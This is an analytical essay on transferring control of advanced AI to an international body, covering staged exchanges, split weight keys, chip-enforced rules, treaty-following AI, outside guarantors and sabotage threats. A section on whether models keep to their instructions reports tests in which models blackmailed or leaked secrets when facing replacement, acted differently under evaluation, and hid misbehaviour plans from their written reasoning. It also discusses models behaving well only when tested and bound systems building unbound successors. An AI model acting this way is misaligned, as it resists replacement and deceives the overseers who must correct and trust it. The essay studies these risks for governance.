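An example shows how large the steps of a handoff could be. Suppose the leader hands over a share *x* of its remaining control in each round, and the receiving body gives something of equal value in return at the same time, such as money in an account that only the leader can use. Completing the rest of the exchange is always worth a fraction *v* of what remains, allowing for the delay, and *d* is today's value of a benefit one round later. A side that takes its instalment and withholds its own saves *x*, but loses the rest of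 the exchange, which is worth *d* × *v* × (1 − *x*). It therefore keeps its word if

*x* ≤ *dv*/(1 + *dv*).

If *v* is 20% and *d* is 0.95, the limit is 0.19/1.19, or about 16% of the remainder. The first step can move 16% of the leader's control, the second can move 16% of the remaining 84%, and so on. Ten steps can move about 82% of the leader's control in total.

| Value of completing the rest | Largest safe step | Control moved after ten steps |
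|---|---|---|
| 5% of what remains | 4.5% | 37% |
| 20% | 16% | 82% |
| 50% | 32% | 98% |

The exchange is therefore fastest when both sides have a lot to gain from it. For the rest of the exchange to be worth 20% despite the delays, each side must value what it receives about 25% more than what it gives up, so the delays waste about a fifth of the benefit.

The steps must also be balanced. The American plan of 1946 had stages too, but the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets long before the United States gave up any bombs.

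A missed step is hard to interpret because the side that missed it may be cheating or may have had a real problem, such as a fire in a chip factory. *A dynamic theory of war and peace* (Yared, 2010) models an aggressive country that demands concessions without knowing how hard they will be for the other side to make. The aggressor needs the threat of war to keep the concessions coming, and temporary wars can break out because it can't tell whether a refusal is justified. A handoff might similarly have to pause after any missed step, even an innocent one, because excusing honest failures would encourage dishonest ones.

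### The trouble with a last step

After ten steps in the example, about 18% of the leader's control remains. If the two sides agree to exchange all of it in an eleventh and final step, each can save 18 by withholding its part and loses nothing, because there is no later exchange to protect. Neither expects the other to deliver, so the eleventh step won't happen. That makes the tenth step the last, and the same reasoning rules it out, and so on back to the first. Yearly payments to a former leader fail in the same way if the receiving body will stop needing the leader's help on a known date.

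The original schedule avoids the problem only because it never ends, so there is always something left to exchange. The leader would never hand over everything, but the remainder would keep shrinking, and the receiving body might tolerate it if it was small.

Exchange in small steps can also work when the ending is uncertain. If there is a 10% chance after each step that the exchange will stop for good, the largest safe step in the example falls only from 16% to 14.6%.

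A deposit lets the exchange finish on a known date. Williamson notes that agreements backed by hostages can have a fixed end, unlike agreements that rely only on the value of future trade. If each side had 18 on deposit, neither would gain by withholding the last 18. The deposit needs to cover only one step, so the sides could exchange everything in six equal steps of just under 17 each. If they exchanged everything at once, each would need a deposit of 100.

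However, exchanging in small steps protects the leader only for things that change hands during the process. The receiving body also makes the leader promises that must hold afterwards, such as a share of future income and freedom from coercion. After the final step the leader has no instalments left to withhold if those promises are broken, so some of the deposit would have to stay in place.

### Why AI strains the method

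A leader can take back chips but not model weights, because the receiving body could keep a copy. Sending the weights in parts would not help much, because a model is nearly useless until the last part arrives. The leader could instead keep its weights and transfer computing time in steps. It could also hand over older models first, so that any copy kept after a breach would be of an outdated system.

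Control may also jump at a threshold. Suppose that whoever has 60% of the computing power can build systems good enough to take the rest. In the example, the first five steps move 58% and the sixth would bring the total to 65%. The sixth step could let the receiving body gain all of the remaining 42, while completing the exchange honestly would be worth only about 7 to it. The leader would refuse to take that step, so the fifth would be the last, and the exchange could unravel from there. A deposit of about 35 would cover the difference if the two sides knew where the threshold was. If they didn't, the leader might want a deposit that large from the beginning.

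Finally, AI may improve faster than the parties can hand it over. Suppose the leader keeps building better systems during the exchange, and everything it hasn't yet transferred grows in value by 19% between steps. After transferring 16% in one step, it would have as much by the next step as it had before. With one step every three months, 19% growth per step means doubling each year. Expected growth makes somewhat larger steps safe, because more is still to come, but growth of about 23% between steps would cancel out even those. Monthly steps could keep pace with faster growth, but inspectors would then have one month instead of three to check that each side had delivered.

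## Shared locks and AI systems bound by the agreement

A deposit deters a party from breaching only if the party would lose more by forfeiting it than it would gain from the breach, and control of the most advanced AI may be worth more than any deposit. The parties could instead try to make a breach impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, meaning a step taken now that removes an option later. In a handoff, the guarantee could be a lock that no member can open alone, or an AI system that won't carry out an order to break the agreement.

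### Splitting the key to the weights

Threshold secret sharing divides a secret among several holders so that a set number of them can recover it, while any smaller group learns nothing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can combine their points to work out the line and find the 7. A single holder learns nothing about the secret, because a line through one point could cross the axis anywhere. To require six holders, the scheme uses a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine.

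A project could encrypt its model weights with a short key and split the key in this way. Under Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", nine founding governments would hold parts of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree to unlock them. This would protect the other founders from the United States, which might otherwise seize the data centres after creating AGI and run the model alone.

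Requiring more parts reduces the risk of theft but increases the risk of deadlock. The table assumes that each of nine governments, independently of the others, has a 10% chance of losing its part to thieves and a 10% chance of being out of reach in an emergency.

| Parts needed | Governments that can block | Chance that thieves can unlock | Chance that too few governments respond |
|---|---|---|---|
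| 3 | 7 | 5% | Almost none |
| 6 | 4 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 1 | Almost none | 61% |

Requiring six parts is a good compromise on these figures, but if each government holds one part, any six of the other eight can unlock the weights without the leader, the United States. The scheme could instead create 12 parts, give four to the United States and one to each of the others, and require nine. The other eight then couldn't unlock the weights without the United States, which would need five of them to do so.

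Splitting a key is a well-established technique. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, has long divided a recovery key among seven people, any five of whom can restore it. Verifying that nobody has an unencrypted copy of the weights is much harder. The engineers who train a model can access the readable weights, and inspectors can't search every hard drive in a country. The lock would therefore have to be in place before training began.

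The lock also stops working once someone copies the unlocked weights. Chips need readable weights to run a model, so a split key protects a stored model far better than a model in daily use. Whoever controls the chips may be able to copy the weights, and the key holders cannot lock that copy again with a later vote. The copy would still need many chips to be of much use, and it would become outdated as the project trained better models.

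### Switches that several governments hold

Forethought would also give the leaders of all nine founding governments access to shutdown switches for the project's data centres. The switches are meant to guard against an American takeover. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, so the switches would also let the United States stop a data centre that an ally had seized.

A switch that any one government can use is quick but prone to false alarms. If each of nine governments has a 2% chance a year of using it by mistake or under pressure, the chance of at least one unnecessary shutdown is about 17% a year. Requiring three governments would cut this to about 0.06%, if their mistakes were independent. But a host that was seizing a data centre would have to frighten only six of the other eight into doing nothing, rather than all eight.

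The host could also cut the cable that carries the order to stop. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a way round this, in which each chip needs a signed licence to operate. If the licence expires unless someone renews it, cutting the cable would also block renewals, and the chips would eventually stop.

Aarne and Petrie describe two opposite ways to issue such licences. If several blocs of states must each approve, any bloc can disable the others' chips. They don't expect states to do this often, but think the power to do it would give lagging states the leverage to make a leader slow down or share its technology. If approval from any one of several major states is enough, the chips stop only when all of those states refuse, which protects the owner from a single hostile government. A former leader would presumably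 want the receiving body's chips to need every bloc's approval and its own chips to need only one state's.

Existing technology can cut the power to a building, but a switch that works even when the host government is determined to defeat it would require new technology. The other governments would have to verify that the switch covered every chip and that nobody had built a way around it. They also couldn't use it to stop copied weights from running on chips elsewhere.

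### Chips that enforce the limits

The technology behind such licences could enforce many other rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview of these guarantees, or flexHEGs. The main added components are a guarantee processor, which checks what the AI chip is doing, and a secure enclosure, which protects against tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines both.

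The chips might, for example, block any training run above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. They would accept new rules only with digital signatures from all or most of the participating states, so no member could abandon the rules overnight. A state able to make its own chips could start producing unrestricted ones, but this would take time, and the others could react. The arrangement would protect each member, including a former leader, from the others, provided that nobody could change the rules without that member's signature.

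States would first have to trust the device, whose designers could have built in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. They think doubling the added cost, for instance from 5% to 10%, would be tolerable. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, unless they thought the blocs were colluding.

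Inspectors would also have to check that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests on perhaps one finished device in 1,000. These tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered device if a cheat slipped 1,000 into production, but only a 0.1% chance if there were a single one. Breaking the limits on training takes many compromised chips, whereas stealing a finished model may take just one, and the thief could then run the stolen weights on ordinary chips. FlexHEGs are therefore better suited to enforcing limits on training than to keeping weights secret.

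Enforced rules can also stop binding one state while still binding the others. A state might secretly find a flaw that freed all its chips at once, then withhold its signature from any update that would fix the flaw or release the other states' chips. Aarne and Petrie think fear of this could make enforced rules unacceptable to key states. They think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, because each side could stop complying as soon as it caught the other cheating.

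Their reasoning rests on a simple model of when a state would restart a race. Suppose a state values winning at 1.5 times the existing balance of power and has a 75% chance of winning if it defects first. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, defecting is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 times the status quo before allowing for the risk of catastrophe. A risk of about 11% is enough to make defecting unattractive. If a secret flaw raised the chance of winning to 95%, the risk would have to be about 30%. A lock that binds only the honest side would therefore deter defection only if states believed the risk of catastrophe was much higher.

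FlexHEGs don't yet exist in a form that rival states could rely on. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop. The advanced chips already in use lack it, so governments would also have to register and monitor them. If the leader's enforceable share is falling quickly, the hardware may be ready too late to help.

### Writing promises into the AI

A lock controls who can run an AI system, but does little to limit what they ask it to do. The parties could also train the system to refuse orders that break the agreement. Developers already describe the behaviour they want in a document called a model specification, or a constitution. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to this document. Forethought's draft treaty would allow members to prohibit an AI that is loyal to any single country or person.

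Patell and Guest see some value in such a clause even if it is easy to evade, because it signals that the government still cares about sovereignty. Rules that made the clause hard to remove would strengthen the signal. But a former leader couldn't depend on a signal if the receiving body had the only powerful AI. The former leader would need the system to obey the clause even when its operators didn't want it to.

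In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) develop this idea in more detail. A treaty-following system would normally carry out its government's instructions but refuse any action that violated a chosen treaty. The proposal extends earlier work on law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe as "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

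Before acting, the system would look for treaty clauses that might apply and interpret them. If the text was unclear, it could consult other law or the rulings of an agreed tribunal. It would then estimate the chance that the action would breach the treaty, and refuse to act if that chance was above an agreed limit. For example, the receiving body's board might try to cut its former leader's share of net revenue by counting foreign aid as a cost. An ordinary accounting system would make the change, but a treaty-following one would first have to work out whether the charter allowed it.

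The need for such a check grows as AI replaces officials. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that a loyal AI system with no respect for law would have little reason to refuse an illegal order, leak it or fear prosecution. They cite experiments in which AI agents complied much more often than humans did when people asked them to cheat.

Treaty-following AI could also exploit loopholes. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a sophisticated system might conclude that the treaty bound only states. They suggest naming the covered AI systems in the treaty and making each state legally responsible for what its systems do.

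### Whether models keep to their instructions

Current AI systems are better at legal argument than at reliable obedience. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that AI-written submissions to the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, received average to superior scores, and a few were nearly perfect. The judges, who didn't know an AI had written the submissions, still found the legal analysis weak.

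Good answers can also conceal bad methods. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models about customary international law, which depends on what states do and what they believe they are obliged to do. The models described the correct way to establish a rule. But when the scholars pressed them on how they had reached their own answers, it turned out that the models had relied on a general search that included unsuitable sources, such as reports by charities.

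Maas and Olasunkanmi also review several tests of obedience:

- Some leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement, often despite direct orders not to.
- Some models behaved differently when they recognised that they were under evaluation.
- When developers penalised models for openly planning to misbehave in their written reasoning, the models learned to leave the plans out of it.

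These results come from 2025 or earlier, so the failure rates may not apply to the systems of late 2026. But the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that a recent system from a leading laboratory could still do serious harm that nobody had ordered, although it didn't test whether the agents would follow a treaty.

The most worrying possibility for a former leader is a system that behaves well only when tested. The receiving body could show the leader a compliant model before the handoff, and both sides could sincerely believe the results, but the model might act differently once it had real power. Training also tends to make models agree with their users, so the body's own AI might favour the body's reading of the charter.

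A dishonest body could remove the restriction. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. The leader would have to verify which model the body was running, that nobody had altered it, and that the body had no other model in a secret data centre. A treaty-following AI therefore depends on the same locks and hardware as the weights do.

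### Weapons that can only defend

A receiving body with a powerful army could coerce its former leader even if its AI systems obeyed the charter in every other respect. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use in an attack. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in 1987. The locks that prevent anyone from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation are a partial precedent, but they restrain individual officers and not the state that owns the weapons.

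Active shields would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, since the owner could otherwise attack with its remaining weapons. Other countries would need to check that the limits were real and that nobody was building replacements without those limits. The weapons would also have to detect accurately whether an attack was under way. Their owner might fake an attack to unlock them, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. Each side would therefore have reason to propose a test that it secretly knew how to fool.

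A geographic limit is simpler. A missile could disable itself on entering the former leader's airspace, so it would need only its own position. Somebody might still feed it a false position, but preventing that is easier than determining who started a war.

Aarne and Petrie consider a drone whose AI would refuse to take part in offensive operations, and rank the idea among the most speculative in their report. The meaning of defence is unclear, since a state might call a strike on enemy missile bases defensive. The owner might also replace the drone's restricted chip with an ordinary one when war began.

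### How a bound system could build an unbound one

A restriction on today's AI does little if the receiving body can use that AI to build a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem. As a possible solution, they suggest that each system help build a new one only if the new one will have the same restriction, including this rule about successors.

Small failures would add up over many generations. If each new system has a 95% chance of inheriting the restriction intact, the chance that it survives ten generations is about 60%. For a 90% chance that it survives twenty, each new system would need about a 99.5% chance of inheriting it intact. AI systems that speed up their own development could reach twenty generations much sooner than people could.

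Human engineers could also get around the rule by building the successor themselves or using a system that predates the rule. And a restricted system could help with ordinary research that later made a new weapon possible. Blocking all such research would mean giving up much of the medicine and technology the members wanted from AI.

Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to offer promises about sovereignty, such as not building weapons that would defeat another country's nuclear forces. Lagging states may prefer limits on AI development that preserve the balance of power, because by the time somebody invents a weapon the promise doesn't cover, they may be too far behind to negotiate a new promise. A leading state that completes a handoff would be in the same position as a lagging state, and would have the same reason to prefer a lasting limit on the receiving body's power.

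### Joint owners with different forecasts

Even an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly would need a rule for serving owners who disagree. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that the obvious rule, giving each owner's interests a fixed weight such as half each, is generally inefficient when the owners have different beliefs. A policy is efficient if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for another, by each owner's own estimate.

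In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An equal split gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. They both prefer the bet, although one of them will end up with nothing.

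Critch and Russell show that every efficient policy has this feature to some degree. An owner who starts with weight *w* and gave probability *P* to what the AI has since observed ends up with a weight proportional to

*w* × *P*.

Suppose two states own an AI equally but disagree about how fast it will change the economy. Each year, the optimistic state thinks income from AI has an 80% chance of doubling, and the sceptical state thinks the chance is 20%. The table shows how the weights change if income keeps doubling.

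| Years of doubling | Weight on the optimist's interests | Weight on the sceptic's interests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% |

The sceptic agreed to this because it expected the weights to move the other way. After three years it has almost no influence on what the AI does and gains little from keeping the agreement. If it could do better by leaving, it will want to leave, so the commitment problem arises again even though both sides designed the AI to share power. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts work only if the owners remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

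A shutdown switch would make this worse, because the sceptic could demand its half back and threaten to stop the AI if refused. The optimist would foresee the threat and value the bet less from the start. The owners could instead agree that neither side's return would fall below what it could get by leaving. Each would expect a slightly lower return in advance, but the loser would have a reason to stay.

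The owners would also have a motive to tamper with the evidence. If official income figures determined the weights, a state could gain influence by falsifying its own figures. Critch and Russell leave for future work cases where owners keep some active control over the AI, as governments surely would.

They mainly hope that better designs for joint ownership will make sharing an AI more attractive than racing to build separate ones. The result helps when the sides disagree about how decisive a lead is, because each can accept terms that benefit it if its own forecast is right. But the side whose forecast turns out to be wrong then has a new reason to break the agreement.

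### When the lock holds a mistake in place

A lock strong enough to bind every member makes their mistakes hard to correct, as does a charter that is hard to amend. Aarne and Petrie note that enforced rules would have to cover technology that even its developers don't fully understand. A limit on the size of training runs, for example, could become useless if new methods achieved the same results with less computing power.

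How serious this is depends on how many members must approve a correction. Suppose a rule turns out to be dangerous, and each of nine governments independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to fix it. If all nine must sign, the chance of a fix is only 13%. If six are enough, it is 91%. But six governments could also remove a protection that the former leader relied on. If each independently had a 30% chance of supporting that, the chance of at least six agreeing would be about 2.5%. It would be much higher if they acted as a group.

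Permanent permissions can cause as much trouble as permanent limits. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow small-scale computing and certain approved uses, such as running a model that has passed safety checks. This would stop a hostile majority from shutting down a member's hospitals. But if an approved model later proved dangerous, nobody could withdraw the permission.

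Locking an AI system's goals has a similar drawback. Patell and Guest point out that being able to change those goals is an important protection against accidents, and that a system built to pass on its restrictions forever would deliberately suppress that ability. A government could use the same technique to make a harmful ideology permanent.

The members couldn't easily solve this by protecting the leader's promises and leaving the safety rules open to change. A treaty-following AI would hold both in the same weights, so retraining it to fix a safety fault might also make it less likely to follow the charter. A former leader would therefore have good reason to demand a veto over repairs, even urgent ones.

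## Force and leverage outside the agreement

Votes, deposits and locks protect a former leader only while the receiving body can't bypass them. The body would find it harder to take away power it has never held. An outside state might promise to intervene if the body broke its commitments. A former leader that is a state might also keep its own weapons, some control over the supply of chips, or the means to disable the body's data centres.

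### Guarantors in civil wars

The best evidence on outside guarantees comes from civil wars. Two states that make peace can each keep an army, but a government and its rebels have to merge their forces into one, and a side that has disarmed can't enforce the rest of the deal. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that this is why fighters often reject peace even after they have settled the issues that divided them. They can disarm slowly and in matching steps, but at some point each side becomes too weak to defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to attack. Even a 5% chance of being massacred may be enough to make a plan unacceptable.

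Walter tested this on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted a settlement as successful if it lasted five years, and defined a guarantee as any outside promise to protect the parties while they carried out the terms.

| | Wars | Lasting settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, with an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Talks, without a guarantee | 11 | 2 |
| No talks | 24 | 0 |

The two settlements that held without a guarantee were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. The parties in both countries had no organised armies of their own to disband. Instead, they bought the loyalty of Colombian generals and Yemeni tribes.

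Guarantors might choose wars that were about to end anyway. To check, Walter looked only at the 17 wars with talks, and the correlation between guarantees and success was still 0.78, compared with 0.84 in the full sample. The war's length and death toll no longer predicted success, though a military stalemate did. She also looked for cases in which the parties had agreed on everything except their safety. In Uganda in December 1985, the government and the rebels agreed to share a new army and its leadership, but no outsider guaranteed the deal, and the rebels went on to win the war.

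In *Committing to Peace*, Walter extended the data to 1992 and reached the same conclusion. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), her review with two colleagues, found a strong link between peacekeepers and peace across many later studies, despite the limits of the statistical work.

Six guaranteed settlements are few, and five years is a short time. Sudan's 1972 settlement rested partly on the personal promise of Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia. Soldiers overthrew him in 1974. Sudan's president abolished the south's self-government in 1983, and the war resumed. A former leader in AI would need its guarantor to last as long as the promises do.

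### Who could guarantee a handoff

Walter thinks a guarantee is credible only if the guarantor

- has its own reasons to keep its promise, such as investments or an alliance,
- has enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and
- shows its resolve beforehand, for example by stationing troops where any attack would hit them.

Nobody meets all of these conditions for a handoff between great powers. If the United States and China both joined the receiving body, no outsider would be strong enough to punish it. If the receiving body were a coalition of democracies without China, China might be strong enough to punish it but would have little reason to fight for American rights. A laboratory that hands control to its own government is in an even weaker position, because the government controls the strongest force in the country.

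But Walter also found that parties who kept more of their own strength could manage with a weaker guarantor. Haile Selassie sent no troops to support Sudan's agreement, which gave the south its own government and tax revenue, and half the soldiers in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 agreement offered little more than cabinet seats and needed the support of 14,000 American troops.

The same trade-off appears in the running example, where the receiving body promises a leading state 60 out of 100 and the state needs to expect at least 50.5. Suppose the body will certainly try to break its promise, but a guarantor may force it to deliver all 60. If the state could secure 30 by itself, the guarantor would have to be about 68% reliable. If it could secure 45, about 37% would be enough. Outside help may still be essential. Nigeria offered the Ibo, who had tried to secede, an amnesty and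 police units drawn mostly from their own people, but they would not accept without a guarantor.

Military strength mattered most to the fighters. In 1977 Robert Mugabe, a leader of the guerrillas fighting white rule in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), discussed a settlement with its prime minister, Ian Smith. Mugabe said he would rather control the army and let Smith have every seat in Parliament than have a parliamentary majority while Smith kept the army.

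### Keeping the deterrent

A leading state could hand over its AI and keep its nuclear weapons and armed forces. These would protect the United States, and China if it joined, but a laboratory would have no such protection. Germany and Japan would depend on American weapons for theirs.

Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival much better than its income. Suppose nuclear war would cost the former leader 1,000, and the body is withholding the 30 that the leader has no other way to collect. Even if a nuclear threat were sure to recover the money, the leader should make it only if the risk of war were no more than 3%. If the body withholds only 1, the limit is 0.1%, and the leader would probably accept the loss. The body could then withhold a little more the next year.

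Conventional forces are more useful than nuclear weapons in small disputes. If some of the body's data centres were on American soil, American soldiers could surround one over a missed payment without threatening anyone's survival. This leverage would fade once the body could do without those sites or defend them with its own automated army. Nuclear weapons would probably remain useful for longer. Fearon thinks AI is very unlikely to make a well-protected arsenal useless.

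Fear that AI might let a rival destroy a country's missiles in a first strike could be dangerous by itself. A government that expected to lose its missiles this way might plan to launch them on warning of an attack, or let local commanders fire without orders. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. With faster weapons, there might be no time for such a judgement.

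A former leader could also use its forces to demand more than it was promised. A nuclear threat to do this is weak for the reason just given, but soldiers around a data centre could extort extra money as easily as they could collect what the leader was owed.

### Withholding chips

MacAskill's proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI" makes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding members because the chip industry can't do without them. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought lists ways such countries could press the United States to share control. They could refuse to supply it with chips or machines, or threaten to supply China instead. They could also ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI.

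Forethought suggests these threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires little of the United States. That argument doesn't apply to a complete handoff, in which the receiving body would gain far more by breaking its promises.

Supply-chain leverage mainly protects the allies from an American majority. If the United States were the former leader, it would have some leverage too, since American companies design most of the leading AI chips and ASML's machines use light sources from a factory in San Diego. But it would need to keep legal control of those companies to use that leverage. If the handoff also gave the receiving body authority over chip exports, the leverage would pass to that body.

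An embargo works slowly because the chips already delivered keep running. Suppose the body has been doubling its stock of chips every year. Six months into an embargo, it would have 71% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after two years 25%. If better methods also tripled what each chip could do every year, the body's systems would keep improving quickly. An embargo could therefore punish a long series of missed payments, but it couldn't stop a seizure of power that took three months. A body planning to cheat could also stockpile chips first.

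This leverage would probably fade earlier than a nuclear deterrent would. It would be nearly gone once the body could design chips and build the factories and machines to make them. Leverage over China could end sooner if its own chip industry caught up.

False alarms matter less here, because a supplier that halts shipments by mistake can resume them. Extortion is the greater danger. If a halt would reduce the body's payoff by 20, an irreplaceable supplier could demand concessions worth nearly that much to keep shipping, even if the body had kept every promise. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. Within weeks it had suspended them for a year under a deal in which the United States suspended some of its own export restrictions. The pressure worked quickly, but it also gave other countries a strong reason to find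 new suppliers. A threat to supply China with better chips could backfire more seriously, by starting the race that the handoff was meant to end.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff in which no state dares to seek dominance through AI because its rivals would disable the project. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The threats range from secretly sabotaging a training run to destroying a data centre.

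The proposal was meant for rival national projects, but a former leader could also threaten a receiving body with cyberattacks or missile strikes. Perhaps half a dozen states have hackers skilled enough or missiles accurate enough to do this, so smaller members would be protected only if one of those states took their side.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that such a standoff would last. It is stable only while states can see and sabotage one another's projects. Both are fairly easy today, when training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security also has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival governments to get in. They rate the risk of war in this scenario as high, the same as if the United States raced for dominance, but the risk of losing control of AI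 as lower.

Wildeford and Delaney expect mutual sabotage to fail. They add that AI progress has no equivalent of a missile launch, an unmistakable event that everyone agrees is the moment to respond.

*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of these objections by proposing that states make their data centres more transparent, build them far from cities and announce in advance how they would escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja have since answered critics in the essay *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends deterrence as the best available way to restrain a race and avoid a war between great powers. This is a fair reply to critics who offer nothing better, but it is less persuasive against Barnett and Scher, who propose an international agreement to build the means to halt dangerous AI development and eventually to use them.

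The transparency measures also depend on the cooperation of the party under threat, and a receiving body that meant to cheat would first end those measures. A former leader could reduce this problem by requiring remote sites and open inspection as conditions of the handoff.

This invented example shows how often a threat of sabotage could misfire. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the body is secretly preparing to break its promises. The former leader's spies would report 80% of real plots, but would also report a plot in 10% of the years without one. After one report, the chance that the plot is real is only about 30%. If an attack would do the former leader 20 units of harm, and would prevent 60 units of harm if the plot is real, the former leader should attack only when that chance is above a third, so it should wait. A second, independent report would raise the chance to 77%.

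After one report, a small, reversible step such as demanding an inspection makes more sense than an air strike. But if the body could complete its plan within weeks, the former leader might not have time to wait for a second report.

### Sharing the power to intervene

A 2026 proposal would spread the power to disable AI projects among many states. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few remote, closely monitored sites and develop AI there. It could punish a member by cutting its access to the best models and, in the worst cases, to computing power in general. Members would hold remote off-switches that would work if about 30% of members agreed. As a last resort, states with suitable missiles could destroy a site without anyone's permission.

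The proposal is meant to fix a weakness in MAIM. Even if states had equally good AI, they would compete to automate their factories and armies, and could secretly convert civilian robots to military use. The organisation would therefore monitor what its members did with AI as well as how they trained it.

If each member had one vote, the 30% rule would protect a former leader less in a larger body. The leader would need two allies to use the switch in a body of nine, but 17 in a body of 60. In a large body, the missiles might be its only independent protection. The leader would be safer if votes on shutdowns were weighted in its favor, or if the charter let it trigger a short pause alone.

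The low threshold makes it hard for a majority to shield a dangerous project, but it also allows blackmail. Any 30% of members could threaten to shut the project down unless they received a larger share. The threat would be most credible from members with the least to lose. A state that got 30 from the project would be reluctant to stop it, whereas one that got 2 and had a secret project of its own might welcome a shutdown.

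The proposal also recommends using threats to create the organisation. France, Britain or a wider European group would warn that they might intervene if anyone took AI past certain vaguely defined limits outside a cooperative framework. They would threaten trade restrictions and sabotage first, with missile strikes as a late resort. The author hopes this would frighten governments and voters into cooperating, but admits to being unsure whether it would do more good than harm. A leading state might respond by burying its data centres and speeding up its AI development. Even if it gave in, it would be handing control to the governments that had threatened it, and would have good reason to ask what they would demand next.

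### When the levers fail together

A former leader could keep several of these levers in case one failed. If each of three levers had an independent 50% chance of still working in ten years, the chance that at least one would work would be 87.5%. But advanced AI could weaken them all at once, since the same systems might design chips, defend data centres and hunt for submarines. If the same breakthrough were the only threat to all three, the chance that at least one would work would be only 50%.

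The leader would therefore gain more from adding a lever that fails for a different reason than from adding one that depends on the same limits of AI. Nuclear weapons hidden from any sensor and a monopoly on chipmaking machines would fail for fairly different reasons, but monopolies on the machines and on the chips they make would both fail against a body that could build its own factories.
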